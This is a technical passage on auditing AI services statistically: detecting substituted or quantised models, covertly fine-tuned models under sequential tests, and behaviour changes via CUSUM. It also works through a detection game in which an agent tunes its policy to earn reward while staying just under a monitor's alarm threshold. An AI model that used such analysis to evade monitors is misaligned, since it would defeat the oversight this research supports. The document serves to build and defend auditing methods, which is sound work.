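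Collecting more data makes false positives more common, because with enough data a test will detect any difference, however harmless. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CertClaim* for coding agents, whose providers may switch the reasoning mode or add a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request). When they compared honest services with one default configuration, the average false positive rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0% with four.

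The remedy is to use a composite null, which here is a set of acceptable configurations. The usual procedure tests the service against each configuration separately and raises an alarm only if every test rejects. If the service runs configuration $c$ from this set, the test against $c$ rejects with probability at most $\alpha$, so the probability of a false alarm is also at most $\alpha$. Adding more tests cannot make a false alarm more likely. With this approach, the false positive rate in the experiments on coding agents never exceeded 3.9%, whatever the number of tasks.

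Accepting more configurations makes deviations harder to detect. The limit from the previous section, $\alpha+\beta\ge 1-\mathrm{TV}$, applies to every acceptable configuration, so the one closest to the deviating behaviour sets the limit. The 2024 audit used a small composite null, since it accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. For Llama-3 8B on the Wikipedia task, the detection rate fell from 62% to 30% for a watermark and from 30% to 7% for 8-bit weights. Part of this drop comes from using a false positive rate of 1% instead of 5%.

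Statistical tests cannot determine what belongs in the acceptable set. On 20 coding problems, Llama-3.1 8B had an average accuracy of 67% with 32-bit weights and 39% with 16-bit weights, and the audit accepted both. A customer who uses the model to write code might well object to the 16-bit version.

### API-TAIL and the state of auditing in 2026

By 2026, researchers were designing audits around the composite null from the start. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses *partial substitution*, in which a provider answers only a fraction of requests with another model. A different temperature or system prompt makes all responses somewhat more or less probable under the claimed model, whereas a substitute model produces a few responses that remain very improbable. The method uses this difference to detect substitution.

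The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model but only the text of the service's responses. For each response, the claimed model gives a score:

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t \bigl(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}} .$$

The *surprisal* $s_t(T)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model, run at temperature $T$, gives to the token at position $t$. $H_t(T)$ and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal when the token at that position is sampled from the model. A score of 3 means that the response's surprisal is three standard deviations above the average for the model's own text.

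The auditor then chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the scores over all responses closest to zero. This *alignment* absorbs any shift that affects the whole batch. The evidence is the number of responses whose score still exceeds 3. To set a threshold for this number, the auditor runs the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold.

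Variation among honest responses raises the threshold for an alarm. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, 200 honest responses would contain an average of 0.27 scores above 3, and two such scores would be enough for an alarm. For short responses from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models in the study, API-TAIL requires eight.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. They also built mixtures in which a similar substitute model answered 10% of requests. For Qwen the substitute was the previous release, and for Gemma it was a smaller model of the same family.

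| Claimed model and response length | Highest false positive rate at an honest endpoint, 200 requests | Detection rate, 200 requests | Detection rate, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

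The 6.9% exceeds the 5% for which the auditor calibrated the threshold. The 5% guarantee covers only configurations in the auditor's pool, and a real endpoint may use one outside it. When the researchers removed from the pool five configurations with repetition or presence penalties (settings that discourage a model from repeating itself), the false positive rate for short responses at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%.

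Across all substitutes, the detection rate at 200 requests and 10% substitution was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. In these mixtures, the claimed model ran locally in its default configuration, so the figures do not measure how well the audit would detect a provider that substitutes another model and also uses an unusual configuration.

The study also recalibrated the Hamming test and the rank test of Zhu and colleagues over the same configurations. On short responses, both had a detection rate of 0.00 at 10% substitution and 200 requests. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Hamming test, which received two responses per prompt instead of its usual ten, but a separate check with ten responses also gave zero for two substitutes at substitution rates up to 25%. API-TAIL without alignment did no better in three of the four settings, because its threshold then had to cover every acceptable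 temperature. These zeros therefore reflect the loss of power from using a broad null hypothesis more than the tests' performance as originally used.

API-TAIL also misses some substitutes. When the previous Qwen release was served from the developer's own platform and gave long responses, the audit detected it at most 7% of the time, at every budget and substitution rate in the study. The audit flagged one provider that documents its own system prompt in 79% of runs with short responses and 99% with long ones. That provider's behaviour did deviate from the reference, but customers could have learned why from its documentation.

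### What tolerance costs

A composite null requires someone to list the acceptable configurations. A *tolerant test* uses distance from the reference instead, accepting any service that is close and rejecting any that is far. Computer scientists have worked out how many samples such a test requires.

Suppose there are $n$ possible behaviours. The reference gives them known probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_n$ and the service gives them unknown probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The distance between the two is

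$$\lVert p-q\rVert_1=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-q_i\rvert ,$$

which is twice the total variation distance. *Identity testing* asks whether $p$ equals $q$ exactly or is at least a distance $\varepsilon$ away. For a fixed probability of error, such as one third, the best test needs a number of samples proportional to $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. This is far fewer than the number of behaviours when $n$ is large, so the test can succeed without ever seeing most of them.

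The test promises nothing about a service that is close to the reference but not identical. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, call it unrealistic to assume that anyone knows a distribution precisely. They therefore study a test that must accept when $\lVert p-q\rVert_1\le\varepsilon_1$ and reject when $\lVert p-q\rVert_1\ge\varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is smaller than $\varepsilon_2$. It may give either answer in between. With $r=\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2^2$, their theorem bounds the necessary number of samples $m$ from both sides:

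$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{n}{\log n}\max\{r,r^2\}\;\lesssim\; m\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt n}{\varepsilon_2^2}+n\max\{r,r^2\}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The first term on each side is the number of samples needed for exact testing, and the second is the number added by tolerance. The second term grows almost in proportion to the number of behaviours rather than to its square root.

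Take a million possible behaviours and a rejected distance of 0.1, which is a total variation distance of 0.05. The leading terms of the two bounds are then as follows:

| Accepted distance $\varepsilon_1$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact test) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 107,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 172,000 | 1.1 million |
| 0.05 | 1.9 million | 25.1 million |

A tolerance of 0.001 adds almost no requests, but a tolerance of half the rejected distance raises the lower figure from 100,000 to nearly two million. These figures omit constant factors, so they show how the requirement grows, not how many requests an auditor should plan for. The lower bound in the last row has the right order of magnitude because other tests attain it up to a constant factor whenever the accepted distance is a fixed fraction of the rejected distance.

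A tolerant test needs more samples than an exact test because it must determine how large a difference is, not just whether one exists. When $\varepsilon_1$ is close to $\varepsilon_2$, this is nearly as hard as estimating the distance itself. If the auditor knows the reference only through samples, even the exact test needs more of them. In the example, the leading term of its sample count rises from 100,000 to about 215,000, while the number of extra samples needed for tolerance stays the same.

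In *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing*, Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021) show that for many other properties of a distribution, tolerance at most squares the number of samples needed, apart from logarithmic factors. These are the properties that do not depend on the names of the outcomes, such as the number of different behaviours that occur.

A single distance threshold can also be the wrong criterion, regardless of sample size. Lu and colleagues measured how far various changes moved the behaviour of a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-27B. Three authorised configurations had median separations of 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units from the default, while three modified versions of the model, including one that no longer refused harmful requests, were only 1.7 to 3.1 units away. A tolerance wide enough to accept every authorised configuration missed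 all three modified versions and caught only 26.3% of substitutes overall. Checking against a list of authorised configurations can distinguish the two groups even when the acceptable changes are larger than the unacceptable ones.

### What a well-chosen kernel gives up

The theorem describes the worst case, in which the deviation may be spread over the behaviours in any way. Real deviations have more structure. The square root of $5\times10^{256}$ is about $2\times10^{128}$, yet Gao and colleagues detected quantised models with 250 samples from each source. Quantising a model changes how often it uses particular tokens at particular positions, which is what the Hamming kernel measures. On one set of Wikipedia prompts, the Hamming test detected 4-bit weights in 93% of trials, compared with 5% for a test that counted only identical responses.

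Structure can also reduce the number of extra samples that tolerance requires. If an auditor can sort the million behaviours in the example into 1,000 types, the leading terms for the last row fall to between about 7,000 and 28,000 samples. Some distributions already put nearly all their probability on a small set of outcomes. Chakraborty and colleagues show that an auditor can learn such a distribution approximately with a number of samples proportional to the size of that set, even without knowing the set in advance.

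Sorting the data into types hides any deviation that changes behaviour only within a type. The Hamming kernel also misses some deviations, because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Gao and colleagues prove that different distributions can therefore have an MMD of zero.

The previous section's agent that tosses a coin instead of alternating between reading and writing is such a case. Its Hamming MMD from the reference is zero, so more runs would not help a test based on that measure detect the deviation. Yet over 100 calls the two policies are almost perfectly distinguishable, because the reference policy can produce only two different records and the deviating agent would almost never produce either. The kernel that counts identical responses is nearly useless on Wikipedia text, but here it gives an MMD of about 0.5 and would detect the deviation after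 a few runs.

The Hamming test's insensitivity also appears with real models. In the 2024 experiments, other tests could always tell 16-bit from 32-bit weights given enough samples, while the Hamming test's detection rate rose only slowly as the sample size grew. This may suit an auditor who considers 16-bit weights acceptable, since they then have less harmless variation to allow for.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ignores the text of an agent's answers and records only which of several equivalent tools the agent picks, such as one of three email programs. Its kernel scores 1 if two samples show the same choice in the same situation and 0 otherwise. The resulting test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment. When a provider added its own system prompt, the false positive rate was 7%, compared with 67% for the Hamming test and 53% for the rank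 test. With enough samples, the test detects any change in the tool choices it covers, but it cannot detect a model that picks the same tools and writes different text.

An auditor who knew the deviation in advance could choose the right kernel, but the likelihood ratio would then work even better. Lu and colleagues recalibrated five existing tests over all authorised configurations and found that each missed at least one substitute for at least one model. The Hamming test distinguished five commercial models from all their substitutes. For Qwen3.5-27B, however, it rated an honest service as more suspicious than the version that no longer refused requests more than half the time. The tool-choice test distinguished Qwen3.5-27B from all its substitutes but exceeded its 5% false positive limit on three other models.

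Their own method, CertClaim, combines several kinds of evidence and passes a service only if a single authorised configuration explains all of them. Without this condition, a substitute could pass if its tool choices fit one configuration and its text fit another. In their experiments, the method kept its guaranteed false positive rate in all 18 settings, and a substitute looked more suspicious than an honest service in over 99% of comparisons on average. The guarantee assumes that the auditor's list contains every configuration an honest provider may use. An honest change to a configuration outside the list can still cause an alarm. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao and Huang (2026) found the same problem with services that resell access to models.

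## A fine-tuned model under continuous test

The audits in the previous section collect a planned number of responses and give one verdict. A customer who uses a model every day may prefer to examine each response as it arrives and stop as soon as the evidence is strong. One reason to do so is that a provider can *fine-tune* a published model, or train it further, and keep serving it under the old name. This section covers only changes made before monitoring begins. A change partway through needs a different test.

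### Why repeated checks inflate false alarms

Suppose a monitor in the running example applies a fixed-sample test with a 1% false positive rate after every call. It raises an alarm when the reference policy would have at most a 1% chance of producing at least as many unusual calls as observed. An unusual first call has a probability of exactly 1%, so it raises an alarm. After that, an alarm takes two unusual calls up to the 15th call, three up to the 44th, four up to the 83rd and five at the 100th. Each check has a false positive rate of at most 1%, but the risk accumulates over repeated checks. The probability of at least one false alarm reaches 1.8% after 15 calls and 3.1% after 100.

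*Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), a paper on online experiments, notes that the false positive rate of a continuously monitored test tends to 100% as the test goes on. A fixed-sample threshold stays a constant number of standard deviations above the expected count, about 2.3 for a 1% test. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest chance fluctuations after $n$ observations grow like $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard deviations, so they eventually exceed any constant threshold.

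Researchers make the same mistake. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant (cited in Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022, *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*).

### The sequential probability ratio test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that allows a check after every observation. His *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations so far:

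$$M_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_1(x_i)}{P_0(x_i)} .$$

The monitor raises an alarm as soon as $M_n$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 100 for a false positive rate of 1%. (Wald's original version also had a lower threshold at which it accepted the reference. The one-sided version here never declares the agent normal and simply keeps watching.)

In the running example, seven unusual calls in a row would bring the product to 128 and set off an alarm. Because the monitor checks continuously, it needs more unusual calls than the fixed-sample test does: eight instead of five after 100 calls, and 21 instead of 19 after 1,000.

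The false positive guarantee rests on a property of the product under the reference policy. The expected value of the next factor is

$$0.01\times 2+0.99\times\frac{0.98}{0.99}=1,$$

so on average the product neither grows nor shrinks. A process with this property is called a *martingale*. Let $\tau$ be the first call at which the product reaches $1/\alpha$, and let $N$ be any number of calls. If the monitor stops at $\tau$ or at $N$, whichever comes first, the product at that point still has an expected value of 1. It is never negative, and it is at least $1/\alpha$ in every run with an alarm by call $N$. Hence

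$$1=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\bigl[M_{\min(\tau,N)}\bigr]\;\ge\;\frac1\alpha\,P_0(\tau\le N).$$

The probability of a false alarm by call $N$ is therefore at most $\alpha$ for every $N$, so the bound holds however long the monitor runs. This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains it with a gambling example, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

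The actual false positive rate in the running example is about 0.8%, below the permitted 1%, because the product usually *overshoots* 100 instead of landing on it exactly.

### E-processes

The product of likelihood ratios is the simplest example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, no matter when the test stops. The proof above uses only these two properties, so any e-process gives a valid sequential test with the same threshold.

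The general definition is useful for a composite null, where the e-process's expected value must stay at or below 1 under every acceptable behaviour. Ramdas and colleagues compare such an e-process to a gambler who plays a separate game against each acceptable behaviour and reports only the smallest of the fortunes.

Suppose the operator in the running example accepts any share of unusual calls up to 1.5%. The monitor can then use the likelihood ratio of 2% against 1.5%. If the true share is $p$, the expected factor is $p(0.02/0.015)+(1-p)(0.98/0.985)$, which is 1 at 1.5% and less than 1 below it. The monitor can therefore use the same running product of these factors to test every acceptable share. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, show that in cases like this one, comparing with the nearest acceptable behaviour also makes the expected logarithm of the evidence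 grow fastest.

### The shortest possible detection time

If a sequential test has a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ and is certain to catch the deviation eventually, its expected detection time satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\tau]\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_0)} .$$

In the running example with $\alpha=0.01$, this is 4.605/0.00391, or about 1,180 calls.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) derives the bound from the data-processing inequality. The record up to the alarm has a divergence of $\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\tau]$ times the divergence of a single call. The monitor eventually raises an alarm with probability 1 under the deviating policy and at most $\alpha$ under the reference, so the divergence of this event is at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$. By the inequality, the event's divergence cannot exceed the record's, so $\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\tau]$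 is at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the divergence of a single call.

The bound holds for every $\alpha$, and the ratio of the SPRT's expected detection time to the bound tends to 1 as $\alpha$ goes to zero. At any given $\alpha$, overshoot adds a little to the detection time. Agrawal and colleagues use an argument that gives an upper limit of $(\ln(1/\alpha)+\ln 2)/\mathrm{KL}$ on the expected detection time whenever one observation adds at most $\ln 2$ to the logarithm of the product. The running example meets this condition, and the limit there is about 1,350 calls. The expected detection time is about 1,240 calls when calculated from an estimate of the average overshoot.

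On average, the SPRT needs far fewer calls than a fixed-length test with error rates of 1% each, which needs about 3,100. However, the SPRT's detection times vary widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 900 calls. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) reports smaller reductions in a type of survey experiment, where tests that allow early stopping often reduced the average sample by more than a quarter.

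The bound depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, so a tenfold cut in the false positive rate adds only about 590 calls. Widening the null raises the bound much more. For a composite null, Agrawal and colleagues prove the same bound, but using the smallest divergence between the deviating policy and any acceptable one. Accepting shares of up to 1.5% reduces the divergence from 0.0039 to 0.00077 nats per call and raises the minimum from about 1,180 calls to about 6,000.

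### The sequential detection game

These results take the deviating policy as given. A provider that fine-tunes a model chooses the new policy for a reason, and a monitor that knows the reason can work out which deviation to look for. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee et al., 2026) formulates this as a game between an agent and a monitor.

At each step, the agent receives a prompt $x$ drawn from a fixed distribution, and its policy $\pi$ produces a response $y$. The monitor then updates a sequential test of the hypothesis that $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The probability that the test ever raises a false alarm must be at most $\alpha$. Deployment ends when the test raises an alarm. The agent then receives the sum of the rewards $r(x,y)$ for all its responses, and the monitor loses one unit for each step.

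Harris and colleagues assume that some policy has a positive average reward and that the reference policy has a negative one, because otherwise the agent could follow the reference policy and collect rewards forever. They also assume that there is a test with a finite expected detection time for every policy that differs from the reference.

The monitor's best reply to a given policy is the SPRT against that policy. The agent's expected total is the expected number of steps multiplied by the average reward per step, which for small $\alpha$ is approximately

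$$\ln(1/\alpha)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\bigr]} .$$

The agent therefore maximises reward per nat of divergence, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Let $\lambda^*$ be the maximum of this ratio. A policy that attains it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda^*},$$

which is the reference policy with more weight on well-rewarded responses. When the agent uses $\pi^*$ and the monitor tests for $\pi^*$, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, at least to leading order in $\ln(1/\alpha)$. This is a *Nash equilibrium*.

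The formula also shows that, with only one prompt, the log-likelihood ratio of a response under $\pi^*$ is exactly its reward divided by $\lambda^*$. The test then adds up the agent's rewards and raises an alarm when the total reaches $\lambda^*\ln(1/\alpha)$. Harris and colleagues prove that the test catches every policy with a positive average reward, in each case after the policy has earned about this total. The monitor can thus limit the agent's total gain even if the agent's policy differs slightly from $\pi^*$.

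In the running example, suppose each unusual call adds one unit to the agent's reward and every call, unusual or not, subtracts 0.015 units. The average reward is then −0.005 per call under the reference policy and +0.005 with 2% unusual calls. The ratio is greatest at a share of 2.1%, where $\lambda^*$ is 1.29, so the monitor should test for that share. With $\alpha=0.01$, the agent's total gain is about six units plus overshoot. An agent with 2% unusual calls reaches that total after about 1,190 calls, only slightly more than the minimum for a monitor given the exact share.

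### The KL penalty as a price

Developers already fine-tune language models with an objective of this kind. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces responses, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to give those that score well. To keep it from losing useful behaviour in the process, developers commonly subtract a penalty for divergence from the original model:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\bigr].$$

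$\lambda$ is usually chosen by trial and error. The equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ solves the same problem with $\lambda=\lambda^*$. Harris and colleagues therefore interpret the penalty as the loss from becoming statistically distinguishable from the reference, and $\lambda^*$ as the loss per nat of distinguishability. To find $\lambda^*$, they train a policy with a trial value and check whether its reward exceeds the penalty. If it does, $\lambda$ is too low, and otherwise it is too high, so each training run halves the remaining range.

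The interpretation assumes a monitor that ends deployment when it raises an alarm. A developer who openly fine-tunes its own model faces no such monitor and may have good reasons to choose another value of $\lambda$. The divergence is still informative because it is measured in the direction that determines detection time. If a fine-tuned model differs from the original by 0.1 nats per response, even an observer who can compute both models' probabilities needs at least 46 responses on average to detect the difference at $\alpha=0.01$.

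### Auditing experiments with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B

Harris and colleagues tested the method on a provider that charges by the token and so has an incentive to make responses longer. In every round, the model continued the same prompt, "Once upon a time". The reward was the number of characters in the response minus the reference policy's average length and a small margin, which made the reference policy's average reward slightly negative.

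The agent and the monitor each fine-tuned their own copy of the reference model with this reward. The monitor thus knew the reference and the incentive but not the policy that the agent had deployed. Its SPRT used its own copy as the alternative. The researchers compared it with an SPRT that used the agent's actual policy, which no real auditor would have, and with a mixture test that averaged the likelihood ratios of policies trained with a range of penalties. They set $\alpha$ at 5% and averaged over 100 trials. Each cell gives the average number of responses before detection, followed by the false positive rate:

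| Model and margin | Agent's actual policy | Monitor's own copy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.00; 0% | 1.08; 0% | 1.02; 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.49; 4% | 6.61; 6% | 20.36; 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.89; 3% | 5.31; 1% | 9.47; 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.75; 4% | 4.40; 3% | 6.23; 9% |

The fine-tuned Qwen model differed so much from the original that any of the tests could usually detect the change from one response. With Llama, the monitor needed about two and a half times as many responses as the test that used the agent's actual policy. When the margin was small, it needed far fewer than the mixture did.

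The mixture's observed false positive rates exceed their theoretical limit, and the paper does not explain why. An average of likelihood ratios with fixed weights is an e-process, so Ville's inequality limits its false positive rate to 5%. If that limit held, 20 or more false alarms in 100 trials would occur less than once in a million experiments. One possible cause is that the probabilities used to score the responses differed slightly from those that generated them. Until someone finds the cause, the mixture's figures are a weak baseline, and the low false positive rates of the other two tests are better seen as an experimental result than as confirmation of the theorem.

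### What the result needs

The analysis assumes that prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The false positive guarantee holds without this assumption if the monitor multiplies the correct conditional probabilities given the history, but the detection time and equilibrium calculations depend on it because they treat every step as contributing the same expected evidence. The experiments met the assumption by repeating one prompt, so they do not show how the test would perform on varied prompts.

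The monitor must also compute the probability of each response under both the reference and the alternative. Published weights make this possible, but errors in the probabilities raise the false positive rate here too. If the true share of unusual calls under the reference policy is 1.2% and the monitor uses 1%, the chance that the SPRT ever raises a false alarm is about 8% instead of 0.8%. If the true share is above 1.44%, the product grows over time and a false alarm is certain to occur eventually.

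The monitor's knowledge of the reward matters as much. In the experiments, the monitor knew exactly what the agent was rewarded for and used the same training method. If a provider also cared about computing costs or customer ratings, the resulting policy could differ from the one the monitor tests for.

The equilibrium is exact only as $\alpha$ approaches zero. At $\alpha$ = 5%, the threshold is 3.0 nats. A policy that the best test catches in 2.49 responses must diverge from the reference by at least 1.2 nats per response, so overshoot past the threshold can be a large part of the total. The experiments support using the likelihood-ratio test more than they support the formula for its detection time.

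### When the deviating policy is unknown

An SPRT with the wrong alternative may never raise an alarm. In the running example, the product for a 2% alternative shrinks over time whenever the true share is below 1.44%. A monitor using this product would miss a rise to 1.3% in about three out of four runs, no matter how long the runs lasted.

The usual remedy is to spread the test over many alternatives. The monitor computes the product $M_n^{(k)}$ for each of $K$ candidate policies and takes a weighted average:

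$$M_n=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k M_n^{(k)},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1.$$

If the operator fixes the weights in advance, the average is again an e-process. It is never smaller than $w_kM_n^{(k)}$, so if candidate $k$ is the true one, the expected detection time is at most about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\ln(1/w_k)}{\mathrm{KL}(P_k\,\|\,P_0)}$$

plus overshoot, where $P_k$ is the distribution of a call under candidate $k$. With equal weights, ignorance costs $\ln K$ nats. In the running example, ten candidates add at most about 590 calls to the minimum of 1,180, and a million candidates add about 3,530.

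A mixture loses little only if one of its candidates is close to the agent's actual policy. For Llama with the smallest margin, the mixture of Harris and colleagues contained ten candidates, so it should have lost at most $\ln 10=2.3$ nats. At 1.2 nats or more per response, that loss would add at most two responses. The mixture needed about 18 more responses than the test that used the agent's actual policy, so most of the delay must come from candidates that were not close enough to that policy.

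The monitor can also learn the alternative during the run. Before each observation, it estimates the deviating policy from the data so far and uses the estimate in the next factor. The expected factor under the reference policy is still 1, because the monitor chose the estimate before it saw the outcome. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the raw observed frequencies, which can give zero probability to an action that has not yet occurred. If that action then occurs, the product falls to zero and stays there.

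In the running example, the monitor can avoid this by adding half a count to each kind of call before estimating the shares. With 2% unusual calls, it then needs roughly 2,100 calls on average instead of 1,240, but it can detect a change in either direction. If the agent stops making unusual calls, the alarm comes after about 850 calls.

*Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan, 2025) proves that in a broad class of problems, methods that learn in this way eventually accumulate evidence as fast as if the alternative were known. It also gives matching upper and lower bounds on the expected detection time. Such results can be hard to turn into a guarantee for a particular audit. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) designs a sequential test to detect providers that overcharge, and considers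 a rule that learns from past data how strongly to weigh each new observation. It notes that this rule is asymptotically optimal but that useful bounds on its expected detection time are difficult to obtain. It uses simpler weights for its own bound.

A monitor that must eventually catch every deviation, however small, faces a further cost. Agrawal and colleagues prove that as deviations approach the reference, the expected detection time generally has to grow at least in proportion to

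$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}}\ln\ln\frac{1}{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

The extra factor grows very slowly as the divergence shrinks, from 1.7 at the running example's divergence to 2.5 at a thousandth of it. An operator who needs to catch only shares of 2% or more can avoid this factor, because those deviations are all at least a fixed distance from the reference.

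## A stream of behaviour that changes at an unknown time

An agent may follow its reference policy for months and then begin to deviate, perhaps after a software update. The sequential probability ratio test is slow to detect a late change. In the running example, where the share of unusual calls rises from 1% to 2%, the logarithm of the test's product falls by an average of 0.0031 per call while the agent follows the reference policy. After 10,000 calls it is about 31 below its starting value. If the agent then starts to deviate, the logarithm rises by 0.0039 per call on average, so it needs about 8,000 calls to return to its starting value and about 1,200 more to reach the threshold.

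*Change detection* is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. In the basic form of the problem, calls before call number $\nu$ follow the reference distribution $P_0$, and calls from $\nu$ onwards follow $P_1$. The monitor is given both distributions but not $\nu$, and it should raise an alarm soon after the change.

### Average run length and worst-case delay

A monitor that reacts quickly whenever a change occurs must respond to a short stretch of suspicious calls, and the reference policy will eventually produce such a stretch and cause a false alarm. Change detection therefore limits how often false alarms occur rather than ruling them out. The usual measure is the *average run length*, the expected number of calls before an alarm if the agent never deviates. The operator sets a minimum $\gamma$ for it, such as one million calls.

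The false-alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per call or per run. With $\gamma$ at one million calls and runs of 1,000 calls, about one run in 1,000 contains a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which tries to detect when a language model starts to make things up, counts false alarms per token and notes that the rate per document differs by a factor of the document's length.

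The delay depends on when the change comes and on what the monitor has seen by then. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), no procedure with a given average run length has the smallest expected delay for every possible change time. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden therefore proposed to judge a procedure by its worst case. If $T$ is the call at which the alarm comes, the *worst-case delay* is

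$$\sup_{\nu\ge 1}\;\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu\bigl[(T-\nu+1)^+\mid x_1,\dots,x_{\nu-1}\bigr].$$

The expectation averages over the calls after the change. The inner maximum takes the worst history before the change, ignoring histories of probability zero, and the outer maximum takes the worst change time. The positive part, marked $+$, counts an alarm before the change as zero delay. A later criterion by Pollak is less strict because it averages over the possible histories instead of taking the worst one (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026).

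### The CUSUM procedure

In 1954 E. S. Page published a procedure now known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". The monitor keeps a single number $W_n$, which starts at zero. After each call it adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and if the result is negative it resets the number to zero:

$$W_n=\max\Bigl\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\ln\frac{P_1(x_n)}{P_0(x_n)}\Bigr\}.$$

It raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$.

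In the running example, an unusual call adds 0.693 and an ordinary call subtracts 0.010. With a threshold of 13.8, twenty unusual calls in a row set off an alarm. So does a longer stretch in which unusual calls are frequent enough to outweigh the ordinary ones.

The reset makes the procedure fast after a late change. However long the agent has behaved normally, $W_n$ is never below zero, so there is no deficit to make up. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) defines the procedure in an equivalent way, in which the monitor raises an alarm when the log-likelihood ratio of the calls from some starting point to the present reaches $h$. CUSUM thus tests every possible change time at once while storing only one number.

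The worst time for a change is when $W_n$ is at zero. $W_n$ can be at zero at any time, so the worst-case delay is the same for every change time (*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, 2022), and one can calculate it as if the change came at the first call. If the threshold is set so that the average run length is exactly $\gamma$, no other procedure that meets the same requirement has a smaller worst-case delay.

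A threshold of $h=\ln\gamma$ is always high enough, because the average run length is at least $e^h$, a result that *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) attributes to Lorden. To see why, add up the likelihood ratios for all possible change times $k$:

$$D_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\;\prod_{i=k}^{n}\frac{P_1(x_i)}{P_0(x_i)} .$$

Under the reference policy, each of the $n$ terms has expected value 1, so $D_n$ has expected value $n$. If the monitor stops at its alarm, the expected value of $D_T$ is the expected number of calls, $\mathbb{E}[T]$. At the alarm, one of the terms is at least $e^h$ and none is negative, so $D_T$ is at least $e^h$, and therefore $\mathbb{E}[T]\ge e^h$.

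### How short the delay can be

After the change, each call supplies an average of $\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_0)$ nats of evidence, and an average run length of $\gamma$ requires about $\ln\gamma$ nats. The classical limit on the worst-case delay is therefore

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_0)}\,(1+o(1)),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $\gamma$ grows. CUSUM attains this limit. In the running example, with one false alarm per million calls, it is 13.8/0.0039, or about 3,500 calls.

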